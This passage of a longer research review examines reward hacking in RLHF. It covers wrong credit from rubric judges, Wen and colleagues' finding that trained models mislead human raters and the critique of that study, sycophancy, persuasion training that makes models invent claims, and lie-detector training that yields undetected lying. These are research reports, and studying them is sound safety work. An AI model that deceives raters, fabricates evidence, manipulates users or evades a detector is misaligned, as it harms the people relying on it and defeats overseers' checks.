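The researchers did only a small amount of human checking. Two of them tested the model judge that produced the clean score by rating answers from 24 training steps themselves. Their scores were reasonably close to the judge's, differing by 0.095 on average on the scale from 0 to 1, but 24 steps spread over several runs can't show whether the judge became less reliable once hacking began. In another check, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from, and agreed closely on whether a trick was visible. This agreement supports the findings about when hacking occurred, but not the quality scores.

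Testing with a planted bonus also doesn't measure how often ordinary judges have flaws worth exploiting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied unplanted flaws. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. A credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it. On medical prompts, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

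About a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit involved criteria that required two things when the answer supplied only one. For example, a criterion might require a warning that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys and raise blood pressure, and the judge would accept an answer that mentioned only blood pressure. Splitting such criteria into separate items should remove some of these errors.

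Even with the stronger judge, training made the model's answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, though more complete. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those that graded without it preferred the original model's. This fits Farrow and colleagues' finding that rubrics often miss planted errors. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so it would be good to know whether people agree with them.

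### More data and fresh ratings

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with newer models, including a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that rule exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise it by about 15%, and going on to 100,000 would raise it by another 12%. (For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but either way the returns diminish quickly.)

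Their theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising further mostly exploits the reward model's errors. The experiments are limited because the researchers found each peak using the gold score, which a developer wouldn't have, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

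The slow growth continued even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. This is reassuring if raters are careless, but not if they all prefer the fluent ibuprofen answer, because more data doesn't remove a shared bias.

Another weakness is that training moves the model's outputs away from the ones raters compared, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can collect fresh ratings of the new outputs, fit a new reward model and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score. They assumed, without testing it, that a and b stay the same in every round. The calculation also suggests that new rounds correct only the errors caused by unfamiliar outputs, not those caused by ordinary noise.

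*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation, again using a reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, though it limited how much the model could improve. The simulation can't test whether real raters would catch whatever the newest model had learned to hide, because its simulated rater applies a fixed standard of truth.

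### Ensembles and early stopping

An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores, so that an answer only one model rates highly earns little. Aouad and colleagues cite two older studies in which this reduced over-optimisation. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Reward models that learned from the same raters can share the same errors, and if they all give high scores to fluent medical answers, taking the lowest score changes very little. Ensembles are still common, and *RubricArmor* (2026) lists them among the usual remedies.

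*RubricArmor* also describes the related idea of leaving out a random selection of a rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* itself proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins.

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the model, near the point where true quality peaks. It takes little extra work and avoids most of the damage, but it doesn't raise the peak. In the best-of-n example, stopping at the perfect time would give a gain of 0.83, and a better reward model could raise that limit.

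Developers can't rely on the training judge's score to decide when to stop. In all four main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at or very near the end, even though the panel's score had peaked much earlier in two of them. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Developers need a second measurement that training doesn't raise directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the model on unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a reason to stop, although the stronger judge can be wrong too.

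Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric asks for, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, the model has probably stopped learning anything useful from the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can use it to tell when a model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric was any good, so people would still need to read some of the answers.

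## Whether training on ratings teaches models to mislead raters

Reading some of the answers helps only if people can still see what is wrong with them. A reward model can give high scores to answers that use tricks any reader would notice, and a developer who spots such a trick can discard the language model that produced it. But if training on ratings also makes errors harder for people to see, the developer may mistake a worse model for a better one. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether this happens. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the test, and the two groups still disagree about what the result means.

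### An experiment with real raters

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks that had reference labels. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

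The training rewards were cheaper substitutes for these labels. For the passage questions, one model was trained against a reward model built from people's ratings of similar arguments, and another against one built from votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a rater. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in its suite. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two raters.

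Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had up to three minutes. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had completed a trial round, which removed careless raters, and earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them.

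| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

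Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it got wrong don't affect the comparison. In the first row, the share of these wrong answers that raters accepted rose from two in five to two in three. Their overall error rate ended above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

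More than 70% of the raters became less accurate in each passage setting, and nine of the ten did with programs, so a few gullible raters can't explain the drop. Raters didn't put in less effort either, since they used their full three minutes on the passage questions with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540). The programming result is statistically weaker, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

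The raters' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments more consistent and made its invented quotations fit them. The original model also invented evidence, but this was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments ended up supporting the other answer. The trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so raters relied on testing them. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, and its clear layout made the bug easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the suite but passed every test the rater wrote.

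For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, given only for correct answers and fully working programs. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the substitute rewards. On the passage questions, raters often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to write convincing arguments. This suggests that the problem came from the substitute rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

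The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. In earlier work, this kind of detector had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the model in this experiment.

### Missing passages

In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues described their methods as "standard, innocuous practices". Much of the paper's importance depends on whether that description is accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in ICLR's 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that the set-up was far from standard.

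Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage. The reward models therefore couldn't check whether a quotation was real or an answer correct, and could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

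A model in that position mostly has to guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model, before any reinforcement learning, chose B 88.5% of the time. In the original experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, as expected from guessing between two options. The easiest way to earn more reward was to argue better for a guess. In the ibuprofen example, this would be like having a judge who had never read about lisinopril train a chatbot that hadn't either.

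The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. In the version of their critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

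### The rerun and the reply

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the one that used passage questions and a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2, which couldn't read such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, the model had enough information to find the right answer, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as training increased its score from the imperfect reward model.

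In a second run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but took the passages away again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but unlike in the run with the original code, it didn't fall as the reward rose. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing information entirely caused the reward hacking. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference too, and the researchers didn't have the computing time to test them separately. The new prompts described a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not, which would discourage the invented quotations that had fooled the original raters.

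The bigger gap is that nobody showed the corrected model's answers to raters. The model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and its arguments for those wrong answers could have become more convincing even as its accuracy improved. The original paper's most worrying result was the rise in the false positive rate, and the rerun doesn't show whether that would have happened with the faults corrected.

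In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long text either. They add that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may still have to do it. They still consider the result unintended because they hadn't told the model to deceive anyone, given it deceptive examples to copy or explicitly rewarded deception.

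The first of these defences is only partly convincing. A rater can check something in three minutes, and the raters in this study had the passage. The original paper also didn't describe omitting the passages as a design choice. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, so few readers would have understood what the omission meant.

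Both groups agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback, and they consider it a plausible risk for future models. They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens in ordinary RLHF, where paid raters supply the feedback.

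The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that when a model can't work out the right answer and the judge can't check it, training on the judge's verdicts can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people paid to catch them. The faults affected the training, not the human study that measured this effect. These conditions are realistic, since people ask chatbots about many things that neither the model nor the raters know well. But the increases of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate are a poor guide to typical chatbots, whose training includes many questions they can answer. The faults affect the programming result less, although its reward came from two tests and not from anyone's ratings.

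### Agreeable answers and feedback from users

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Suppose the man with the sore back had said he was fairly sure ibuprofen was safe with lisinopril and asked only about the dose. The fluent answer would confirm his belief, while the hedged one would have to correct him. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests is called sycophancy.

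The standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, which found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the prompt in the human part of that study explicitly told the model to deceive people. The finding therefore shows that people can fall for a persuasive answer that agrees with a mistake, but not how often an ordinary model writes one. The models of 2023 are also a poor guide to current ones.

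Training directly on users' feedback is probably riskier than training on paid raters' verdicts. A paid rater judging an answer about whether ibuprofen is safe for someone has instructions, may have the medicine's leaflet, and has no personal stake in the answer. The user who asked may be hoping for a particular answer, and will press thumbs-up long before any kidney damage appears. If users press it more often when the chatbot agrees with them, training on those clicks will make the chatbot more agreeable. The best-known commercial case of this is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

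Carroll, one of the three critics, had already studied this risk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. The critics' distinction between users and paid raters matters here because evidence that models learn to mislead one group doesn't automatically apply to the other.

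### Training a model to sell

A model that wins more customers gives advertisers what they want, but it may also start making more false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts, chose one and gave their reasons. One version of the training taught the models to imitate the winning texts, and the other also taught them to predict the audience's comments. Both models had instructions to stay truthful.

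El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after the version of training that included comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. A model can therefore learn to persuade real people by training on simulated customers.

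The evidence that this model also became less honest is very weak. GPT-4o checked the model's pitches against the original product descriptions and flagged 2.28% for misrepresentation before training and 2.60% after. The paper reports this as a 14.0% increase, which is about three extra pitches among 1,024 products. GPT-4o ran the check three times, and in two runs the share was identical before and after training. The paper's abstract also pairs the 14.0% with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other version of the training.

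Some of the other results are stronger. When the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies, the same kind of training raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate rose in all three runs. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the first audience, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Election disinformation rose by about a quarter on average with the first audience and not at all with the second. Populist language increased in every case, but it is debatable whether that counts as a fault in a campaign statement.

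Buyers' choices can reward a false claim. In one of the examples, a pitch written after training said that a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The claim makes the case sound more appealing, and a shopper who reads only the pitch can't tell that the model made it up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than simulated ones and penalise fabrications, so training on real people's feedback could turn out differently.

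### Training a model to win convictions

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger increase in fabrication. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model acted as the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence. Another acted as the juror and, after reading each of the prosecutor's three messages, reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

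Two small Qwen models became much more persuasive within 100 training steps, measured against a juror that started at a probability of 10%. The 4-billion-parameter model raised the juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter model's increase went from 37 points to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made up more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings they hadn't trained in.

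Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials, controlling for how easy each case was to win. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the strategies most closely associated with a higher probability of conviction. Logical argument was also associated with it. The reward didn't depend on whether the models' methods were honest, so training could strengthen whichever methods were easier to find.

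The models didn't always recognise their inventions as false. When the researchers showed them their own made-up claims and asked whether each was true, models from later in training wrongly accepted more of them than earlier ones did. Yet models at each stage found it easier to reject claims invented later in training than those invented earlier. The inventions had apparently become more obvious, whereas Wen and colleagues reported the opposite for the arguments that misled their raters. The juror model was still persuaded, but a person with the evidence list might not have been.

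Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the dishonesty:

- Telling the models which strategies were acceptable reduced misaligned strategies by 6% to 14% before reinforcement learning. Adding example trials written by GPT-5.4-mini, from which the researchers had removed any with misaligned strategies, cut them by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. Much of this improvement disappeared once the models were trained to win convictions.
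- Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.
- Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy cut their number by more than half. With the instructions and clean examples as well, the reduction was 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one.

The combined method worked best, but it made the models less persuasive than training without a penalty did. Their effect on the juror grew by 31% and 48.5%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the first experiment (the prompts differed, so the comparison is rough). The penalty also reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The same model played the juror, decided the penalties and checked for misaligned strategies, so some of the apparent improvement may come from dishonest wording that this model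 doesn't flag.

### Which findings involved people

These experiments differ in where the training feedback came from and who judged the results.

| Study | Training feedback | Judge of the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, passages | Reward models based on human ratings or votes | 35 people | Neither the model nor the reward model had enough of the passage |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | The two easiest tests | 10 people | Shortened problems; no human ratings in the reward |
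| Chandna and colleagues | Reward model based on votes, with the full passage | Answer key | No raters |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | GPT-4o, and people for one sales model | Little change in honesty in the model that people judged |
| Wei and colleagues | Simulated juror | The same model that played the juror | No people in the main experiment |

None of these studies trained a model on ratings from people who could check the answers and then measured whether new raters missed more of its errors. InstructGPT was trained more realistically and made things up less often than GPT-3, but that lower rate doesn't show whether its remaining inventions were harder to spot.

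Researchers have yet to run an experiment in which they give a current model and its raters the material they need, train the model on the ratings, and then show new raters its wrong answers from before and after training. The questions should include some that raters can check and some that they can't. For the ibuprofen question, researchers would train one model on ratings from people who had the two leaflets and another on ratings from people who didn't. The existing evidence suggests that the second model would be more likely to learn to sound right, but nobody has measured the size of the difference.

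## Choosing between benchmark and training target

Developers can't wait for that experiment before deciding how to use a batch of ratings. They have to either train a model on the ratings or hold them back, using them only to accept or reject finished models. A simple calculation, well known in AI safety, suggests that the results can be very different, even though holding ratings back can look like a gentler form of training because both end with a model that raters like.

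### Rejecting a bad model or training it to pass

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them would produce a good model. The developer also has a test that 90% of good models and only 10% of bad ones pass. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and runs the test at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be good and 90 of those would pass, but 90 of the 900 bad models would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does.

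Now suppose the developer uses the test in training and adjusts every model until it passes. If a small change is enough to get a bad model through the test, training may well find that change without making the model good. All 1,000 models would then pass, but still only 100 would be good. A model that passed would have a 10% chance of being good, the same as one picked at random.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule if the models are independent draws from the list, the test's error rates are correct, and the developer keeps the first model that passes. The 10% is a conjecture about what training does. Training against the test might instead fix the fault the test is meant to detect.

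Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment that bears on this conjecture. They built a lie detector that reads a small language model's internal activity, and used it to help label about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Simulated labellers preferred the deceptive answer 73% of the time if the detector missed it, but only 5% of the time if the detector caught it. Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on those preferences, so lying without being detected was the best-rewarded behaviour.

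With reinforcement learning, how often the trained model deceived depended on how many lies the detector caught. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the model's answers were deceptive. When it caught 57%, deceptive answers rose to 93%, and almost all of them got past the detector. The change came abruptly, at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept the model honest. Another method, which learns from the labelled pairs without having the model generate new answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

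So training against a test can produce an honest model or one that lies almost all the time. The labellers were simulated and preferred undetected lies by design, and Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the approach would work for much larger models. But a developer can't assume that training will keep the share of good models at 10% or raise it.

### The same calculation for raters

Here is a version for raters, again with invented numbers. A company trains many candidate models to answer medical questions, and 30% of them are accurate enough to release. Raters read a sample of each candidate's answers. They pass 85% of the accurate candidates and 25% of the rest. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 candidates with the ratings kept out of training, and with three possible effects of training on the ratings.

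| Use of the ratings | Accurate candidates that pass | Other candidates that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 255 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 59% |
| Training target, no gain in accuracy | 255 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 38% |
| Training target, modest gain | 340 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 49% |
| Training target, large gain | 434 of 510 | 294 of 490 | 60% |

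In the last three rows, training has made the inaccurate candidates more convincing, so raters pass 60% of them instead of 25%. If the share of accurate candidates stays at 30%, a candidate that passes has only a 38% chance of being accurate. In the third row, training has also raised that share, but a candidate that passes is still less likely to be accurate than one that passed before training. The share has to reach about 51% for passing candidates to be accurate as often as they were before.

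The general rule is:

odds of being accurate after a pass = odds before × (share of accurate candidates that pass / share of others that pass)

Training on ratings can raise the odds that a model is good before it is tested, while lowering the ratio of a good model's chance of passing the test to a bad model's. An argument based on only one of these effects can't settle whether training is worthwhile. A developer who would have released a model without any check gains from anything that raises the odds, but one who relies on raters to catch bad models also has to consider the ratio.

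### Objections to the calculation

A company's ideas usually aren't independent. They tend to share a base model, a team and a set of assumptions, so they may mostly succeed or mostly fail together. Suppose there is a one in five chance that half of the ideas on the original list work, and a four in five chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being good. But a developer who keeps going until a model passes will eventually get one even if nothing on the list works, so that model has only an 18% chance of being good. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 6%. Developers should therefore record how many candidates they rejected, because a long run of failures also makes it less likely that the model that finally passed is good.

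Developers also usually try variations on whatever scored well before and release the model with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling for sample size, they estimated that luck had inflated the top scores by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

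These estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks. A deliberate search for high scores can do more damage, as the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues showed. Choosing among a dozen finished models is a much weaker search than choosing among thousands of answers, so it should do much less harm. The developer can reduce it further by fixing the pass mark in advance and scoring the chosen model again on new questions. When Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half, the two scores differed by 2.38 points on average.

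Keeping a test out of training also achieves little if the test is weak or if good models are very rare. If 1% of models are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 1% to 2%. Passing five such tests with independent errors would raise it to 24%, but groups of raters who all like fluent medical answers don't make independent errors.

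A more basic objection is that every training method already contains some measures of quality, while the calculation assumes there are none until the developer adds one. InstructGPT was trained to imitate contractors' answers before it was trained on their ratings, so its outputs already reflected some of their preferences. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back. The choice may depend on timing, since a weak model early in training may be less able to game a rating than a stronger one later. Developers can also use held-back ratings on small, cheap models to learn which ideas to abandon. This is better than returning to the same list of ideas after every failure, especially for a company that can afford only one or two full-sized training runs.

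The machine learning rule against training on the test set is an imperfect analogy for holding human ratings back from training, so it doesn't settle whether to do so. An ordinary test set contains new questions with a reliable answer key, whereas held-back ratings come from people who may make the same mistakes as the people whose ratings were used in training. Other analogies favor training on the ratings; for example, parents don't stop teaching a child to be honest just to keep the child's honesty as a fair test of their parenting.

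But parents see a child in many situations that they didn't prepare the child for. A developer who trains on every available measure has no similar way to tell whether the model improved or learned to get past the raters. The objection justifies training on some ratings, but not on all of them. If a held-back rating reveals a fault, penalising the flagged answers turns the measure into a training target. Giving the raters a missing leaflet or removing bad examples from the training data puts less pressure on the model to hide the fault, though repeated corrections still let some information from the measure into training.

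### What training on ratings adds

The best argument for training on ratings is that they contain information developers can't get elsewhere. Developers can't use an answer key to check whether an explanation was clear to the person who asked, or whether a summary left out what the reader needed. Cundy and Gleave make this point about the inexpensive labellers in their method. Such labellers may be easy to deceive, but they can tell a better honest answer from a worse one, and users know whether a suggestion solved their problem.

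Keeping ratings out of training wastes most of the information in them. A company that uses 10,000 ratings only to decide whether to release a model gets a single yes or no, while training can use information from each rating. Rejecting weaker models also can't produce one better than the best candidate, and ratings used for neither training nor selection don't improve any model. InstructGPT's gains would have been hard to get by training GPT-3 many times and choosing the version that raters liked most.

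Training on ratings and evaluating with them pose many of the same practical problems, but the researchers who work on them seldom read each other's work. Gehrmann examined citations in up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, and found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in work on reward models or evaluation metrics came from the other field. Two small experiments suggest that this separation does some harm. In one, Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on the hard cases in a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi was right on 86% of the hard cases from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It was about level with the best large model from English into German, but clearly worse on translations into English.

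In the other experiment, the task was to judge whether the original article supported the statements in a summary. A metric trained for this task correlated with human judgments at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose model judge. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on similar data, but developers who need a judge for one narrow task should still try existing metrics before assuming that a larger model will do better.

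Gehrmann suggests that researchers who work on reward models and those who work on metrics could learn from each other. Reward model researchers could define more clearly what they are scoring, and check whether the size of a score is meaningful as well as whether the better answer scores higher. The size matters because training often uses the difference between two scores to decide how much to change the model. Metrics researchers could copy the habit of replacing old models quickly. Both fields could look for misleading patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, and report results on the weakest category instead of relying on an average. Gehrmann would still keep the fields separate, partly because a few shared benchmarks could otherwise determine what everyone trains for.

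### Benchmarks meant to steer developers

Some people publish benchmarks hoping that developers will optimise for them. Such benchmarks are training targets by design, even if the people who publish them never train a model. For example, a company may not want to top a public ranking of the most sycophantic chatbots, and it can't easily reduce sycophancy without a way to measure it.

Existing benchmarks already create some bad incentives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models keep making things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

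The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for errors to match. With a required confidence of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is −1 (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should answer "I don't know". At 95% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.5.

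*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for made-up answers. A separate test can work when fixing the problem doesn't lower other scores, as when a developer stops a chatbot from starting too many replies with "Certainly". But admitting uncertainty lowers scores on most existing benchmarks, so one new test that rewards it would have little influence. This reasoning is persuasive about the incentive, but the paper doesn't show that developers would train differently if the scoring changed. The penalties it proposes also treat all errors alike, although a wrong dose can do much more harm than a wrong date.

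The research organisation Forethought has proposed a broader set of tests. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) calls them "epistemic virtue evals", meaning tests of whether an AI system is honest and careful about what it knows. They would include:

- swapping the company or political view in an otherwise identical question, to see whether the model favours its maker or one side
- changing the user's apparent opinion, to see whether the model's answer changes with it
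- comparing the probabilities that the model states with how often it turns out to be right
- extracting every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer, and checking each against sources
- checking for hedges that hide what the model is committing to

Forethought expects these tests to help in three ways. Developers could train for qualities they can now measure. Public scores would put pressure on companies that might otherwise favour engagement or subtle manipulation. Users, or the journalists and experts who advise them, could choose more trustworthy systems. All three could affect which models people use, but the models will improve only if developers respond to the scores. But the more developers respond, the less outsiders can learn from the scores. Forethought suggests varying the methods from time to time to limit this problem.

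Some of the proposed tests would probably survive optimisation better than others. Forethought would grade probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating its real confidence. One such rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the result. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.21 if it said 70%, and 0.30 if it claimed certainty. A model could still learn to be well calibrated only on the kinds of question in the test. The swapping tests are easier to pass without becoming more useful, because a model that gives everyone the same vague reply shows no bias. *epistemic-bench*, an early attempt at a similar public ranking, averages seven measures with equal weight. Its displayed scores are labelled "demo", so they aren't evidence about the models it lists.

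### A decision procedure

A developer can decide how to use each kind of rating by asking how easy it is to fake, how much harm an undetected error would do, and whether fresh ratings will be available later.

The developer can test how easy a rating is to fake by showing raters wrong answers written to be convincing and counting how many they accept. A better test is to train a small model on the ratings, then have experts label a new sample of its answers. This measures both the change in accuracy and the change in raters' mistakes. The calculation for raters used invented values for both. If raters accept many more errors and accuracy barely improves, the developer shouldn't use those ratings to train the full-sized model.

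The harm from gamed ratings depends on what the model is used for. A developer can later correct a model that has learned to write poems only raters like, but a model that has learned to reassure people that ibuprofen is safe for them when it isn't may hurt some of them before anyone notices.

Fresh ratings have to cover the trained model's own answers, and should use questions and raters that were not part of the training. The developer can train on some of these ratings if it has plenty, but should hold them all back if they are scarce, because training on them could leave it without a good measure of the model.

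For a medical chatbot, these considerations might lead to the following choices.

| Rating | Ease of faking | Harm from an undetected error | Fresh ratings | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' verdicts on whether an accurate answer is clear | Moderate | Low | Plentiful | Train, and check with new readers |
| Claim-by-claim checks against medicine leaflets | Low for claims that the leaflets cover | High | Available at a cost | Train on some and hold back others |
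| Pharmacists' verdicts without a time limit | Low | High | Scarce | Hold back |
| Lay people's trust in an answer | High | High | Plentiful | Measure only |
| Users' thumbs-up | High | High | Plentiful | Look for problems, but don't train on it directly |

When a rating is easy to fake and errors are harmful, it is often best to improve the rating before deciding how to use it, for instance by giving lay raters the two leaflets and enough time to read them. If errors do little harm, the developer can train on an easily faked rating, but should keep the model close to its starting point and stop when fresh ratings stop improving. The developer should also repeat the whole assessment before training a stronger model, which may be able to fake ratings that the earlier one couldn't.

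## Keeping the evaluation out of the training

A company that decides to hold back its pharmacists' verdicts will probably start by leaving their questions and ratings out of the training data. This is necessary but not enough to keep the evaluation separate. The scores can still shape the model through the decisions of people who see them. Training on another signal can also make the pharmacists' verdicts less reliable, even if nobody looks at those verdicts until the end.

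### How an evaluation reaches the model

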